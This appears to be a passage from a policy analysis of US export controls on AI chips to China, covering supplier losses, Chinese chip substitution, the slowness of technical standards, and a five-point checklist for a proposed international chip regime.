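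A 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors, used market data to compare American suppliers of Chinese firms under US export controls with similar companies that did not supply those firms. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to the market when the controls were announced, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards.

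The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries. But a fall in share prices measures what investors expected to lose, and many of the cases predate the chip rules of October 2022. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies react to controls than about the cost of restricting AI chips.

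For AI chips, the worst predictions have not come true. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, warned in 2025 that controls and subsidies together risked "devastating" the American chip industry. In 2020, the Boston Consulting Group forecast that existing restrictions would cost American chip companies 16% of their revenue and eight percentage points of world market share within three to five years. Their share was 48% then and about half in 2024.

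Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025, mainly on H20 chips that it could no longer sell to China. Yet its annual research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later.

Nvidia could afford to lose sales to China because other customers wanted more chips than it could make. The same ban would cost it much more in a slump, when chips that China couldn't buy might go unsold. ASML is more exposed even now, because Chinese orders for its machines are harder to replace.

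China is also responsible for some of Nvidia's lost sales. The Straits Times reports that China has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, although the United States had licensed some sales. China might have been less keen to keep them out if the United States had never restricted chips, so it is hard to say how much of the loss each government caused.

Customers in third countries lose business as well. After the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a report cited by The Business Times. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal with an Indonesian data centre. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips in Malaysia that would have served the Chinese company ByteDance. These projects would have brought income to countries that have no quarrel with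 the United States.

### Whether China replaced the chips faster

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its 2023 share. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The bank UBS thinks domestic makers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects them to reach that share of the high-end market in 2026.

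These percentages exaggerate the progress. Suppose Chinese companies buy 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, and then lose access to 54 of the foreign ones. The domestic share becomes:

40 ÷ (40 + 6) ≈ 87%

A country's chipmakers can more than double their share of its market without making any more chips, if customers there get less than half as many chips as before. Output is therefore a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make almost twice as many in 2026. That growth is fast, but it starts from a low base and much of it depends on foreign memory.

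CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* goes further than most analyses in calling faster adoption of Chinese equipment and products the controls' main effect. Haishi Li, a Hong Kong economist interviewed for Pak's (2026) *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, says the new rule will slow Chinese AI companies but leaves the country's chipmakers with the whole domestic market.

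It is less clear how much of China's push for self-reliance would have happened without the controls. American Affairs disputes the common claim that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively. If American Affairs is right, the controls helped make the effort aggressive, rather than only speeding it up.

Even so, Chinese substitutes will take years to cancel the controls' effect. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and enough for a great deal of military and commercial work.

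### Standards that take longer than chips

A technical standard costs less than an export ban, but it can also hold back progress if it goes out of date. ISO standards usually take about three years, and Nvidia now releases a new chip or a major upgrade roughly every year. Suppose a committee had begun work on a standard for the H100 in late 2022. It would have finished around the time that Nvidia began shipping the B300, which does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B300's TPP is therefore:

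13,500 × 4 = 54,000

That is 3.4 times the H100's score. A standard that contained a performance limit would have been obsolete when it was published, but one that explained how to measure performance or format a chip's identity record would still have been useful. The ITU's X.509 format for digital certificates dates from 1988, and engineers have extended it many times without replacing it.

A common standard can create a much larger market. European telephone administrations began work on a shared digital mobile system, GSM, in 1982, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. Manufacturers could then sell the same phone in many countries, and customers could use it abroad. By 2004 GSM networks had a billion customers.

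GSM took nine years, and it was not the best design in every respect. In the United States, which did not impose a single standard, Qualcomm developed a system called CDMA that let more calls share the same frequencies. The next generation of international standards adopted CDMA's basic method, which would have been harder if every country had required GSM from the beginning.

The ITU's own history includes a less happy compromise. In the late 1980s its members were designing asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), a system for carrying calls and data in small packets of equal size. American delegates wanted each packet to hold 64 bytes, which suited data. Europeans wanted 32, which reduced the delay in phone calls. They settled on 48, plus a five-byte label, so the label took up:

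5 ÷ 53 ≈ 9.4%

of every packet. No engineer had chosen 48 because it was the best size for anything. Many home broadband lines were still using these packets decades later, even though most of the internet had settled on larger packets of varying size. A chip threshold chosen by splitting the difference between Washington and Beijing could last just as long.

### A checklist for a proposed regime

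A government deciding whether to join a chip regime could ask five questions about the text.

1. Does it cover only the chips and buyers that cause concern? Most of the estimated losses in 1985 were on sales to non-communist countries, and the New York study found that suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls. A vague rule would probably make companies more cautious still.

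2. Does every threshold have an expiry date? Huawei's and Cambricon's latest chips can outperform Nvidia's H20, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Refusing to sell the H20 therefore protects much less than it did in 2025. An expiry date would force members to defend an old limit or let it go.

3. Will applicants get a quick answer? Lenders stopped work on the Malaysian loan while the licensing position was unclear, so delay can do some of the damage of a refusal. The American rule of 2023 let exporters ship some chips if officials did not object within 25 days. A regime could use a similar deadline for low-risk buyers.

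4. Are small buyers exempt? The November rule leaves out rentals below about 750 H100s, which spares most university research. Many countries have no alternative to small imports or rentals, since Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. But Chinese institutes with defence ties have bought restricted chips in small numbers, so the exemption should not extend to buyers already on a control list.

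5. Does the regime end unless its members renew it? The controls probably do most to limit China while it is short of memory, and will do less as its factories expand. Before each renewal, members should have to publish estimates of barred buyers' computing power, the gap between models, the output of substitute chips and the sales that suppliers have lost. A fixed date would also help with Chatham House's complaint that allies can't plan around Washington's sudden reversals. Two or three years would be long enough for companies to plan, and short enough to catch a limit that no longer works.
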